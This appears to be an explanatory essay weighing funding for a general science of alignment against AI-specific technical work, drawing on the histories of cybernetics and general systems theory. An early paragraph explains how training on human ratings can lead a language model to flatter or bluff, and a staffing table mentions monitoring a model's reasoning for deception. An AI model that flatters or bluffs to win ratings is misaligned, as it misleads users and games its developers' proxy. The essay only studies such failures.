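# Whether to fund a general science of alignment spanning institutions and AI

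## What a general science of alignment would be, and what else the money could fund

Alignment is the degree to which a system acts in line with the goals or values of the people it should serve. AI researchers mostly apply the word to AI systems, but a firm can also fail to serve its shareholders, and a state its citizens. A general science of alignment would study institutions, groups and AI systems together and look for results that hold for all of them. Supporters think these failures have similar causes in every kind of system, and that funders should pay research groups to study those causes in general. Other researchers would rather the money went to AI-specific technical work, which is research on the training, testing and inner workings of AI systems that aims to make them aligned. They consider that work more tractable and more urgent.

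Schools provide a simple example of drift. An education ministry wants pupils to get a good education but cannot observe that directly, so it judges schools by standardized test scores. Teachers respond by drilling the kinds of questions on the test. Scores go up but become a worse measure of what pupils know. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* to introduce a pattern they also find in economics, ecology and machine learning.

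Something similar can happen to a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Its developer wants helpful and true answers but cannot check every answer for truth. So the developer pays people to rate answers and trains the model to produce the kind they rate highly, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters tend to like answers that sound confident and agree with them, and they miss errors in subjects they don't know. Flattering or bluffing answers can then earn better ratings than honest ones, in which case training makes the model more likely to produce them.

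In both stories one party, which economists call the principal (the ministry, the developer), delegates a task to another, the agent (the school, the model). Test scores and ratings are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the principal wants. The school is also an institution in the everyday sense of a lasting arrangement of rules and roles, like a firm, a market, a court or a state. Some economists use the word more narrowly. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026), a proposal for building AI systems on economic lines, adopts Douglass North's 1990 definition of an institution as a constraint people devise to structure their dealings with each other. By that definition the testing regime is an institution, and the school is an organisation that operates under it. Proposals for a general science cover both, so the everyday sense suits them better.

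Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, gives two reasons why a proxy can diverge from the goal. The first is that whoever designs a proxy has limited time and resources. A test can hold only so many questions, and a journal has to accept or reject a study before anyone knows whether it will replicate. Similarly, a rater has to judge a piece of advice before anyone knows how it will turn out. The second reason is that in any competitive social system, the proxy becomes a target for the competitors. This fits schools better than AI models, since a model in training has no rivals. But training does select among the model's possible behaviours, and John and colleagues word their own account to include selection as well as incentives.

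Bad proxies are one source of drift. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, names two more: the principal may be unable to see what the agent is doing, and there may be several principals who want different things. A ministry cannot sit in on every lesson, and parents, employers and pupils disagree about what school is for. A developer cannot easily find out why a model gave a particular answer, and developers, users and the people affected by the answers have different interests. So anyone who claims that a system is aligned needs to say with whom. LaCroix concludes that the AI alignment problem is a special case of a wider class of coordination problems.

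LaCroix also notes a limit to the analogy. Teachers arrive at the school with interests of their own, whereas a model, in LaCroix's account, has no values until somebody programs an objective into it, and it goes wrong because nobody can write the objective down completely. "Programs" doesn't describe training on ratings well, because the developer never writes down the model's goals and has to find out afterwards what it learned. But if drift in schools begins with teachers' own interests and drift in models begins with a badly specified objective, a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

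### Three strengths of the general claim

When someone says that a school and a language model have the same problem, they may mean that one vocabulary describes both, that tools which work on one will work on the other, or that both obey the same laws. These claims need very different evidence.

The vocabulary claim is the weakest. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) describes alignment at four levels: individuals and families, organisations, nations, and the world. Its worked example is content moderation on social media. A company ranks posts by engagement to earn advertising money, and users end up in echo chambers. American law requires companies to remove little beyond copyright violations and criminal material, so a company can obey every rule and still do harm. The framework identifies one mismatch between the company and its users and another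 between national law and the needs of society. It offers no remedy for either, and Hou and Green recommend it for diagnosing such problems.

To support a vocabulary claim, a researcher would have to show that people who use the shared terms describe the same case in the same way and notice things they would otherwise have missed. That is a fairly low bar, because the researcher doesn't have to show that schools and models go wrong for the same reason.

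The tools claim is more demanding. *Alignment as Institutional Design* is a clear example. It starts from the idea that institutions redirect self-interest without suppressing it. A property right, for instance, leaves people as greedy as before but makes theft a worse option than trade. The paper proposes arranging competition among the modules of an AI system in the same way, so that each module does best by behaving in an aligned way. The best known of the other borrowings is from contract theory, where economists have a formal model of what an agent does when its pay depends on a poor proxy.

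The evidence for a tools claim is transfer, which means using a result from one domain to predict or improve something in another, and testing whether it works. For the modules, somebody would have to build such a system and compare its behaviour with that of a system aligned by existing methods. An argument that property rights and module costs are analogous is a reason to run that test, but cannot replace it. The tool could pass even if schools, markets and models work quite differently inside, since engineers often use methods from another field successfully without a common theory of the two.

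The laws claim is the strongest, because it holds that the same regularity governs every domain and predicts what will happen in each. John and colleagues argue that teaching to the test and many similar problems share one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. Whenever a system rewards or selects on an imperfect measure of its goal, they write, a pressure arises that tends to make the measure worse. They apply the idea to neuroscience, economics and ecology, and add that the failure is often only partial.

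A law of this kind needs to make falsifiable predictions in a domain that wasn't used to formulate it. Those predictions should also be better than what specialists in that domain would make without the law. Teachers, for example, can predict teaching to the test without a general theory. The statement by John and colleagues gives the direction of an effect but not its size. A ministry that accepts it still doesn't know whether its test scores will be worthless in two years or slightly inflated in twenty, and a developer doesn't know how much training on ratings is too much. To help them both, a law would have to supply those quantities, or at least identify the features of a system that determine them.

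The case for funding depends heavily on whether applicants claim that institutions and AI share a vocabulary, tools or laws. Developing a shared vocabulary would take a few papers and perhaps a workshop, and it is hard to see why that would need a standing programme. Shared tools justify particular projects, which a funder can judge one at a time by whether the tool worked. Those projects need people who know the existing research on schools or markets, but they don't need new research on either. Only shared laws would justify paying groups for years to study institutions and AI systems side by side, because a discovery about one would then be useful for understanding all the others. An applicant can easily argue for a shared vocabulary while asking for a budget that only shared laws would justify.

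### Three uses of the money

One option is to fund the general programme, in which a group might compare schools, firms and language models that all work to a proxy, and look for conditions under which the proxy fails in all of them. The group chooses its own questions, and a finding about schools counts as a result in its own right.

AI-specific technical work would start from the model. Researchers might measure how much flattery a given rating scheme produces, look inside the model for what causes it, and change the training until the flattery goes away. They don't need a view about schools, and they can usually tell within months whether a change worked.

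Funders can also hire people from other disciplines to work on questions that AI researchers set. An economist who has spent years studying teaching to the test might help design a rating scheme that is harder to game. As in a general programme, the knowledge would come from the study of institutions, but the work would succeed if it made a model behave better. If the tools claim is true and the laws claim is false, such hiring could provide most of the benefit without founding a new science.

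Funders commonly compare options like these by counterfactual value, tractability and urgency. Counterfactual value is what a grant adds beyond what would have happened without it. Paying a large AI company for tests it would have run anyway adds nothing. Tractability is how much progress an extra year of work is likely to bring. Urgency is how much value a result loses if it arrives late, which counts against slow research if AI systems may become dangerous before it produces results.

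### How many people do this work now

Very few people work on the general programme. One estimate comes from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. A team that included Gavin Leech and Tomáš Gavenčiak published it in December 2025, with funding from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The review covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts the field into about 70 research agendas. For most agendas, the team estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time people as one.

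The agenda closest to a general science is *Aligning what?*. It covers work on aligning institutions with AI in them, AI-driven economies and cultures, and even the separate drives within one AI. The stated hope is that this will turn alignment into "a mature science for managing the transition to an AGI civilization" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Those listed as doing the work include the company Softmax, the Full Stack Alignment project, and the researchers Richard Ngo and Jan Kulveit. Arb Research lists two funders, the non-profit Future of Life Institute and Emmett Shear, who is also listed as doing the work. The table compares the staffing estimate for this agenda with those for four AI-specific ones.

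| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning what? | Treat institutions, economies and cultures, as well as AI systems, as subject to alignment | 5–10 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check the reasoning that a model writes out, for signs of deception or other misbehaviour | 10–100 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret | 50–100 |
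| Reverse engineering | Work out which components inside a model perform which computations | 100–200 |
| Iterative alignment | Nudge models towards better behaviour by optimising their output | over 500 |

On these figures, reverse engineering alone has between 10 and 40 times the staff of *Aligning what?*. The figure for iterative alignment is rougher than the others because it includes the post-training teams at most AI companies, which also work on making a product that sells. Arb Research qualifies it with the words "in some sense". Even on a broader count, the general side has fewer staff than reverse engineering. The review lists *Aligning what?* as one of six agendas under "Multi-agent first", along with work on social contracts, plural values and groups of AI systems. The six add up to 40 to 65 FTEs, including some double counting, because Ngo, Kulveit and Softmax also appear under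 the theory of aligning multiple AIs.

All of these numbers are rough, because the team spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The review's *Methodology* page explains how the team found and sorted papers, but not how it estimated staff numbers. The range for chain-of-thought monitoring, 10 to 100, is so wide that it suggests the team had little idea of the true number, and at the low end that agenda would be no bigger than *Aligning what?*. The gap with reverse engineering is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were well off. The team also estimated that the whole field grows around 20% a year, so the totals for late 2026 are probably somewhat higher. It did not collect funding totals, though it lists a call from Open Philanthropy that offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research.

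The review leaves out policy and strategy and does not try to cover social science in general, so it would not include an economist who studies how test-based pay changes teaching. The figure of 5 to 10 is therefore an estimate of how many people within technical AI safety treat institutions as subject to alignment. Many more people in economics, political science and education research have studied for decades why institutions fail those they should serve, without calling it alignment. A grant for a general science has counterfactual value only to the extent that it pays for work those disciplines don't already do, such as testing one hypothesis on schools and language models in the same study.

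## Cybernetics, 1946 to the 1970s

Cybernetics was an attempt to build one science of control and communication for machines, animals and societies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948, from the Greek for "steersman". Cyberneticians asked how a system keeps to a goal when outside events disturb it, a question closely related to alignment, though they did not use that term. American foundations and the armed forces paid for this work from 1946 to the early 1970s, long enough to see what such a programme produces and how it can end.

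The idea that joined the fields was feedback. The usual example is a thermostat, which *The Cybernetics of Philanthropy* (Shaker and Plater, 2026) also uses. If someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees and its sensor measures 18, it compares the two numbers and switches the furnace on. When the sensor measures 20, the thermostat switches the furnace off, and when the room cools, the cycle starts again. The result of each action becomes the input to the next, and the thermostat needs no information about why the room got cold.

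A ministry that compares test scores with a target and then changes school budgets is also running a feedback loop. A bad proxy in that loop is much like a thermostat sensor mounted next to the radiator. The thermostat holds the sensor at 20 degrees while the rest of the room stays cold. But a radiator can't direct its heat at the sensor, while teachers find out what is on the test and can teach to it, so feedback describes the ministry's side of the problem much better than the school's.

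### What the funders paid for

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity in New York, sponsored ten conferences between 1946 and 1953. The American Society for Cybernetics lists 21 core members and one guest at the first, on 8 and 9 March 1946. They included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired the meeting. *Awakening Cybernetics* (Pangaro and Temizel, 2022) describes an explicit wish to develop a common language, but Umpleby's *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* mentions conflicts, hurt feelings and misunderstandings at the first five meetings. McCulloch concluded that one has to talk to scientists as laypeople when the subject is outside their own fields.

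The conferences were probably cheap. *The History of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation* (Tudico, 2012) puts the founder's gifts to the foundation at about $19 million. Between 1940 and 1945 the foundation spent more than $650,000 on war-related medicine, roughly 60% of its total spending. Ten short meetings of about two dozen people would have cost little by comparison.

People expected far more of cybernetics than its funding could support. Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) is full of mathematics, yet it had sold over 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, according to Stephan, an engineer who reviewed Ronald Kline's 2015 history, *The Cybernetics Moment*. By the early 1950s people expected the new science to help with everything from control hardware to urban planning and the economy. Kline's evidence suggests that mentioning cybernetics helped a grant proposal in those years. Wiener generally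 disparaged what social scientists did with the idea.

Larger sums went to laboratories. In January 1958 the University of Illinois opened the Biological Computer Laboratory under Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese physicist who had edited the Macy proceedings. *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller 2000) lists the laboratory's 25 grants up to 1974, with sponsors and dates but no dollar amounts. Seventeen came from the armed services, 15 of them from the Air Force. The rest came from civilian bodies such as the Public Health Service, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NASA.

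The grants produced some striking machines. Hutchinson's *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world* describes one that counted irregular objects placed on a grid of light sensors, and an "artificial ear" that analysed sound with many filters at once. Both worked in parallel, when hardly any computers did. But Müller notes that the laboratory never supplied a product the military used or considered valuable, which mattered later.

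The Soviet Union had more ambitious plans. Its press called cybernetics a pseudo-science in the early 1950s, but by 1961 the Communist Party's programme counted it among the sciences that would help build communism (Baltic Worlds, *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet*, 2009). Soviet economists proposed a national network of computer centres to plan the whole economy. Officials who stood to lose power reviewed and reorganised the plan until it failed. The institute responsible for the plan got its first computer in 1967 and installed it in a local high school because the institute had no building of its own.

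American officials took the plan at face value. The CIA set up a special branch on Soviet cybernetics. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that if America kept neglecting cybernetics "we are finished". Kennedy's science adviser then convened a panel that included the economist Kenneth Arrow. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who took part in its work, recalled that the panel dismissed the CIA's report as "a fairy story".

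Fear of a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union, like the supposed missile gap, also led to the founding of the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, David Auerbach's review of Kline's book in Issues in Science and Technology, says the CIA created the society. *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) credits a Washington luncheon club with members from the CIA, IBM, Univac and the Atomic Energy Commission. The club's CIA member was Jack Ford, presumably the John J. Ford who ran the agency's task force on Soviet cybernetics, so the two accounts may not differ much. An NSF grant helped the society start a journal.

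### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Cybernetics did produce general results. The best known is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby set out in a 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Ashby was an English psychiatrist who joined the Illinois laboratory in 1961. "Variety" is the number of different states something can be in, and the law limits what a regulator can achieve when it has fewer responses than there are disturbances.

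The law applies when someone can list the possible disturbances and the regulator's possible responses, the regulator makes one response to each disturbance, and different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the response is the same. The number of different outcomes is then at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

Suppose the sun heats a room to between 1 and 8 degrees above the target, always by a whole number of degrees. That makes eight disturbances. The only regulator is a cooler that is either off or takes away exactly 4 degrees, which makes two responses. The best policy is to switch it on from 5 degrees upwards:

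| Degrees the sun adds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler | off | off | off | off | on | on | on | on |
| Degrees above target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Four outcomes remain, and no policy can leave fewer. With eight disturbances and two responses, at least one response has to deal with four or more disturbances, and by the third assumption those four lead to four different outcomes. A cooler that removes 3 degrees does worse, leaving at least five outcomes. The cooler would need eight settings to leave only one.

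Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Eight disturbances have 3 bits of variety and two responses have 1 bit, so at least 2 bits, or four outcomes, remain.

This is a law in the strong sense because it holds for a thermostat, a firm or a ministry, and it gives a number. But its assumptions are hard to meet. Nobody has a list of all the ways a school can respond to a test, and without one the division can't be done. The third assumption also often fails. Thick walls, for example, make a hot day and a warm day feel the same indoors, so several disturbances lead to one outcome before the regulator does anything.

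The law also counts outcomes without ranking them. All four temperatures in the table are too high, and a cooler that always left the room 10 degrees too warm would score perfectly because it produces only one outcome. The person applying the law has to supply the goal, and in alignment the goal is often in dispute.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant, a graduate of the Illinois laboratory, published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", any ministry that controls its schools well, or any developer that controls its AI well, would need an accurate picture of how they work.

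Conant and Ashby proved something more modest. In their model, the system is in one of several states, each with a known probability. The regulator chooses an action based on the state, possibly at random, and the state and action together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if the outcomes have low entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is always the same. The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always respond to a given state with the same action.

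To prove this, suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes does A and sometimes B, and that these lead to different outcomes. One of the two outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always chose the action leading to that one, the outcomes would be less spread out and their entropy would fall, so it wasn't the best regulator. A and B must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the regulator can drop one of them without doing any worse.

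Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are a function of the system's states. But a function can be as simple as "always do A" or the cooler's rule of switching on at 5 degrees, and the cooler contains no representation of the sun or the room. The theorem also assumes the regulator can observe the system's full state, which a principal can rarely do with its agent.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, made a similar criticism in 2021 and offered a repair. In his version, the regulator gets only partial information and has to store it before learning which of many tasks it will face. If the tasks are varied enough, the stored information has to include everything the regulator could have inferred about the system's state. This is much closer to what people mean by a model, but the result needed new assumptions and came about fifty years after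 the original.

### How the programme came apart

By the late 1960s the participants themselves thought unification had failed. Mead had hoped for real interdisciplinary research in the language the Macy group was developing. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she wrote in 1968 in the proceedings of the first conference of the American Society for Cybernetics.

By Umpleby's count, cybernetics split into roughly four traditions. The work of von Neumann and Alan Turing went into computer science, AI and robotics. Wiener's went into electrical engineering, where it covers control mechanisms from thermostats to assembly lines. McCulloch's became "second-order cybernetics", which studies the observer as part of the system. Bateson and Mead brought theirs to anthropology, psychology and family therapy. The engineers had little to do with the others after 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College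 launched AI as a separate field.

Then the military funding stopped. Around 1970, in an attempt to calm campuses during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted military research funds to projects with a direct military purpose, and the Illinois laboratory had no such purpose. The Air Force also dissolved the directorate whose officers had supported the laboratory. In *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, Müller uses private letters to trace the search for new sponsors. In July 1970 von Foerster was in Washington nearly every other week seeking funding. Two years later the laboratory had only one assistant left, whom he was paying himself. In May 1973 the last government office that hadn't yet refused him also turned him down. He retired, and by 1976 the laboratory no longer existed.

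Other American programmes usually ended when their founders retired or died. The American Society for Cybernetics held no meetings in the late 1970s and generally had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 it decided to focus almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, and membership fell to about 100.

Krieg (2005), in *The human face of cybernetics*, concludes that cybernetics failed both as a concept and as a project. Kline dates its end in the United States to 1975. Umpleby, a former president of the society, objects that the theoretical work moved to Europe, where societies and journals have grown slowly but steadily. An international academy for the field, founded in 2010, has over 70 members. This shows that the field survives, but it is very small for one meant to unify the sciences.

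### Shannon's narrow theory and Wiener's broad one

Claude Shannon published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" in the same year as Wiener's book. Both men were mathematicians who had done defence research during the war, and they had reached similar ideas about information at about the same time. But Shannon asked a much narrower question than Wiener did. He asked how efficiently and accurately a channel can carry a message, and he ignored what the message means, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit regardless of how much anyone has bet on it.

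Shannon's information theory is now basic to computer science and signal processing, and physicists use it too. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology thinks the theory outlasted cybernetics mainly because it remained a technical framework, while the legacy of cybernetics is not tied to any particular equations. Wiener's vision of organisms in constant exchange with their surroundings has never had a precise formulation.

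Comparing Shannon and Wiener comes fairly close to a natural experiment, because they had similar training and worked in the same period, but Shannon took a narrow approach and Wiener a broad one. They are only one pair, though, and they differed in other ways. Shannon worked at Bell Laboratories, which had an immediate use for his results. His subject was also easier, because engineers build a telephone line for one known purpose. Nobody designed the nervous system or the economy, so Wiener's programme might have gone slowly however he had framed it.

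A second comparison, within Wiener's own work, removes some of these differences because the author and university were the same, though the difference in difficulty remains. Wiener also solved narrow problems, such as how to filter a signal out of noise and predict where it will go next. That work found a lasting home in electrical engineering, while his broad programme did not.

Information theory shows that a very general theory can work. Shannon made it general by leaving out meaning, which let him treat a telegram and a photograph as the same kind of object and prove theorems about both. A general science of alignment would need a similar simplification, and it isn't obvious what it could leave out. Whether a school or an AI model serves people depends on what those people want, which is close to the meaning that Shannon left out.

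### Why it declined

Umpleby's own explanation is that the systems fields never agreed on fundamentals. He draws on a dissertation by Eric Dent, who found that these fields broke with classical science along eight dimensions, including causality, self-organisation and the role of the observer. Each field chose a different combination, so they disagreed about which questions mattered and developed separate methods. Signs of this disagreement appeared at the Macy meetings. When Ashby presented his model of homeostasis, the way a system keeps itself stable, the engineer Julian Bigelow replied that it might be a beautiful replica of something, "but heaven only knows what".

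Hutchinson gives more weight to funding, which was already going to computer science, AI and robotics before Congress acted. From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded AI so lavishly that Marvin Minsky of MIT recalled not having to choose between projects. The loss of funds explains the closure of the Illinois laboratory well, but it can't explain the split, which came earlier. The engineers had left in 1956, and Mead declared the project fragmented two years before the Mansfield Amendment took hold.

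The Soviet case weakly supports the same conclusion. Cybernetics had much more official backing there than in the United States, and it became a label for nearly any mathematical model or computer simulation. The label allowed geneticists, whose field Stalin's regime had suppressed, to work again under the name "biological cybernetics", but it didn't bring a common theory. The comparison is weak because prestige did not always come with money. Umpleby describes generous Soviet funding, yet the economists with the most ambitious plan waited years for a single computer.

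Funders may also have dropped a good idea too early. Von Foerster's group was interested in networks that organise themselves by learning, while most sponsors preferred symbolic AI, in which people write the rules. Today's AI systems are learning networks, and Shaker and Plater see this as a revival of what cybernetics had anticipated. This counts in favour of the cyberneticians' judgement, but it is weaker evidence of what more money would have achieved, since, as Umpleby admits, nobody at the time knew how to make the learning approach work. Asaro, who studied the laboratory's archives, found that mainstream AI researchers had largely ignored or forgotten its work.

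Hostility from university departments is a third possible cause of cybernetics' decline. Academics in established disciplines often feel threatened by fields that cross into their own, and Müller's account of the reviews of von Foerster's late proposals suggests how this works. A specialist in perception thought the proposed machines couldn't cope with human perception, a computing expert wanted a different programming language, and a third reviewer found the whole thing "incredible". Each judged it by the standards of one discipline. They may also have been right, because von Foerster was proposing in the early 1970s to build a machine that ordinary citizens could question in plain language about society's problems.

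The laboratory had also made itself easy to close. In its first decade it did almost no teaching and had no curriculum of its own. The university paid so little of the cost that research grants had to cover even the secretary's salary. Computer science was also new and interdisciplinary, but it trained students for existing jobs, and universities gave it departments. I don't think hostility towards cybernetics and goodwill towards computer science fully explain the difference.

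The most charitable explanation for the disappearance of cybernetics is that other fields absorbed what was useful in it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi takes roughly this view in *Cybernetics* (1996), crediting the movement with about a dozen useful ideas and pieces of applied mathematics, and with helping to start cognitive science. But Shalizi argues that control works quite differently in detail in an animal, a machine and a society. They share only general ideas such as "feedback" and "you must have an information channel", which specialists already knew. In 2021 Shalizi called this assessment a little harsh and admitted having been too optimistic that every field that needed these ideas had absorbed them. Umpleby gives an example of the resulting duplication: later researchers on complex systems reinvented key ideas and rarely cited the earlier work.

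Other fields' absorption of cybernetic ideas would justify the grants only if the ideas depended on that funding. Shannon's theory and Wiener's work on prediction, the two parts that have lasted best, both grew out of wartime research that began before the first Macy meeting, so the conferences were not their source. The conferences did more for people whose work didn't fit an established field. Von Foerster arrived in America in 1949 with a little-read book on memory, and McCulloch's invitation to a Macy conference put him at the centre of the movement within months. Without that invitation, there would probably have been no Illinois laboratory, and the family therapists and sociologists who later took up his ideas would have had to find them elsewhere.

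## General systems theory

General systems theory was an attempt to find laws that hold for every kind of system, living or not. The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy first proposed it in talks in the 1930s and published it after the Second World War. While cyberneticians mostly studied how systems use feedback to keep to a goal, Bertalanffy also wanted general principles of growth, competition and hierarchy.

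General systems theory came from biology. Von Bertalanffy thought that studying each part of an organism separately could not explain how the parts work together, so biologists also needed laws of organisation. *The History and Status of General Systems Theory* (von Bertalanffy, 1972) says that replacing "organism" in this argument with "social group" or "technological device" gives the programme of systems theory. This is about the broadest possible form of the laws claim, since it covers firms, machines and anything else with interacting parts.

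The economist Kenneth Boulding reached similar ideas from the social sciences but expected less of them. Boulding (1956), in *General Systems Theory*, warned that theories lose content as they become more general, and that "all we can say about practically everything is almost nothing". His modest aim was to find models that work in at least two fields. His more ambitious aim was a "system of systems" that would reveal gaps in existing theory, much as chemists once used the periodic table to work out which elements to look for.

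Boulding sketched such a system with nine levels of complexity. The levels run from static structures, clockworks, thermostats and cells, through plants, animals, people and social organisations, to whatever lies beyond human knowledge. Boulding judged that adequate theories reached only about the fourth level, the cell, and that economists were mostly using clockwork models for a subject at the eighth. Boulding still thought anyone trying to manage an economy was better off knowing some economics, so a model from too low a level can be useful, even though it can't fully explain a school or a state.

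### The society and the Michigan institute

Bertalanffy and Boulding spent 1954–55 at the Ford Foundation's new Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in California. According to *Thinking in systems* (O'Neil, 2025), they won funding there by promising a theory that would solve "problems of organization" and unify the social sciences. They helped start what became the Society for General Systems Research. *The Science of Synthesis* (Hammond, 2003) lists three more founders: the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard, the psychologist James G. Miller and the mathematical biologist Anatol Rapoport.

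The society's 1954 programme had four aims. Members would look for laws and models with the same form in different fields and help transfer them from one field to another, encourage theory in fields that lacked it, reduce duplicated work, and get specialists talking to each other. From 1956 the society published a yearbook, *General Systems*, which Rapoport edited.

For many years the yearbook was based at the University of Michigan's Mental Health Research Institute, which Miller directed. The institute grew out of a group that had been meeting at the University of Chicago since about 1949. Miller (1956), in *Behavioral Science, A New Journal*, recalls "general hopelessness" at the first meetings because the members' technical languages differed so much, but also that members gradually discovered common ideas. In 1955 the university and the Michigan legislature set up the institute on a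 permanent basis.

The Mental Health Research Institute got its name partly to attract funding. James Grier Miller wanted to call it an institute of behavioural science, but the university's president argued that "mental health" would bring steadier support, according to The University Record's *Dr. James Grier Miller* (2003). Umpleby and Dent (1999), in *The Origins and Purposes of Several Traditions in Systems Theory and Cybernetics*, report that funders were told people would have better mental health if they learned to think comprehensively about their dealings with others and their surroundings. Miller's own hopes went well beyond that, and Dingler's *MHRI Plans Research In Behavioral Science* (1955) quotes him as hoping that the method behind control of the physical world "can also give us control over ourselves".

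The research plan was sensible. Staff would propose principles that might hold for cells, people and societies, then test them in laboratories, clinics and social surveys. Miller's journal, *Behavioral Science*, asked for hypotheses that researchers could test at more than one level.

The main product was Miller's book *Living Systems* (1978), which took 25 years. It identifies 19 essential subsystems at each of seven levels, from the cell to the supranational organisation. One is the "decider", a role that a government plays for a nation. Umpleby and Dent consider the scheme particularly useful for formulating hypotheses across levels. But the fact that every system has a decider doesn't show whether the decider will serve the rest of the system. The scheme provides a vocabulary for studying that question, but any laws would have to come from testing the hypotheses.

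Miller left the institute in 1967, and it gradually narrowed to neuroscience. In 1997, when *Behavioral Science* merged with another journal, Miller wrote that nobody had yet reached a comprehensive theory of human behaviour, though it remained attainable. The Illinois cybernetics laboratory closed for lack of money, but the Michigan institute was permanently established and had its own journal, so lack of money is a much weaker explanation for its failure to produce such a theory.

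### One curve with several mechanisms

The society's main method was to look for isomorphisms, which are laws with the same mathematical form in different fields. A standard example is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

For yeast in a flask, N is the size of the culture, K is the largest size the flask can support, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. The left-hand side is how fast the culture is growing. Suppose K is 1,000 units and r is 0.5 per hour. At 100 units the culture grows by 0.5 × 100 × 0.9, or 45 units an hour. At 500 units it grows by 125 an hour, and at 900 by 45 again. Plotted over time, its size follows an S-shaped curve.

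Now suppose people in a town of 1,000 households buy dishwashers on their neighbours' advice. N is the number of owners, and each owner would persuade one household every two months if nobody else had a dishwasher. As more households buy, a growing share of the advice goes to people who already own one. The number of owners then follows the same curve, with time measured in months instead of hours.

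Yeast growth and dishwasher sales slow for different reasons, though. Yeast runs short of sugar or poisons itself with alcohol, while the dishwasher seller runs out of new customers. Adding sugar may let the yeast grow more, but stocking more dishwashers won't create more households to buy them.

Sales data alone don't even show that advice matters. Suppose neighbours never talk, the price falls steadily, and each household buys once the price falls to that household's limit. If most limits are near the middle and few are very high or low, sales again start slowly, speed up and level off. With the right spread of limits, the curve is exactly logistic. A firm that sees this curve and pays owners to recommend the product would be wasting its money.

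A shared equation can still help, partly because a solution worked out for yeast growth also applies to dishwasher ownership. Logistic growth is fastest at half the ceiling, for example, so a forecaster who sees sales peak when there are 500 owners can guess that ownership will level off at about 1,000. This works whatever the mechanism, as long as the curve is logistic.

The equation can also carry an explanation from one domain to another if researchers check each of its assumptions in both. For example, an infection from which nobody recovers and a product that spreads by word of mouth both need contact between people who have it and people who don't. Reducing contact should therefore slow both, which an experiment can test.

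The same caution applies to alignment. If a research group found that, in both schools and language models, pressure to improve a proxy measure at first raises real performance and then harms it, the shared pattern would be a useful warning, but it would not show that one remedy works for both.

Von Bertalanffy insisted that isomorphisms were more than superficial analogies, but he accepted part of this point. He wrote that a general law offers "explanation in principle", and that a specific explanation also needs the special conditions of the system. Most of what a ministry or a developer needs to know is in those special conditions.

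### The critics

Boulding's worry about empty generality applies even to the word "system". In *What is a Systems Approach?*, Ryan (2008) points out that the common definition, a set of entities with relations between them, covers just about everything bigger than an electron. Bertalanffy's basic equation has the same weakness. In it, the rate of change of each quantity in a system depends on the current values of all the quantities. Without a specific form for that dependence, the equation fits nearly anything that changes smoothly.

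David Berlinski's *On Systems Analysis* (1976) attacks the use of such mathematics in biology and the social sciences. An equation can make a vague idea look exact even when nobody has measured its terms or shown that it describes the case.

Ida Hoos's *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972) focused more on practice, arguing that methods from defence and aerospace did not suit social programmes, where people disagree about the aim and analysts favour whatever they can count. Two models by the engineer Jay Forrester, both described by Umpleby and Dent, show why agreement about the aim matters. One showed how delays in passing orders from shops to wholesalers to factories can turn a burst of Christmas shopping into lasting swings in production. Nearly everyone in a firm wants smaller swings, so managers could use the result. The other modelled a declining city and implied that reducing low-cost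 housing would restore prosperity. The model can't settle whether that counts as success, because the answer depends on whether the city should serve its present poor residents or its future tax base.

Robert Lilienfeld's *The Rise of Systems Theory* (1978) treats the systems movement as an ideology that suits experts who want to manage society. Ryan calls the book "particularly spiteful", but *Quo Vadis, Systems Thought?* (Huchingson, 1985) reports that Bertalanffy himself feared a systems technocracy that would treat people as unreliable machine parts. The philosopher Ervin Laszlo, a leading defender of systems theory, nevertheless proposed lifelong systems training for world leaders. This criticism is a reason to be careful about who applies a general theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

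In *General Systems Theory* (1997), Cosma Shalizi calls the field an offshoot of cybernetics with "far less to recommend it". Shalizi allows that some of its advocates did good work, but gives the general theory no credit for it. The early yearbooks had many interesting articles, especially Ashby's, but "nothing remotely resembling a general theory of systems", and the yearbooks' quality fell steadily.

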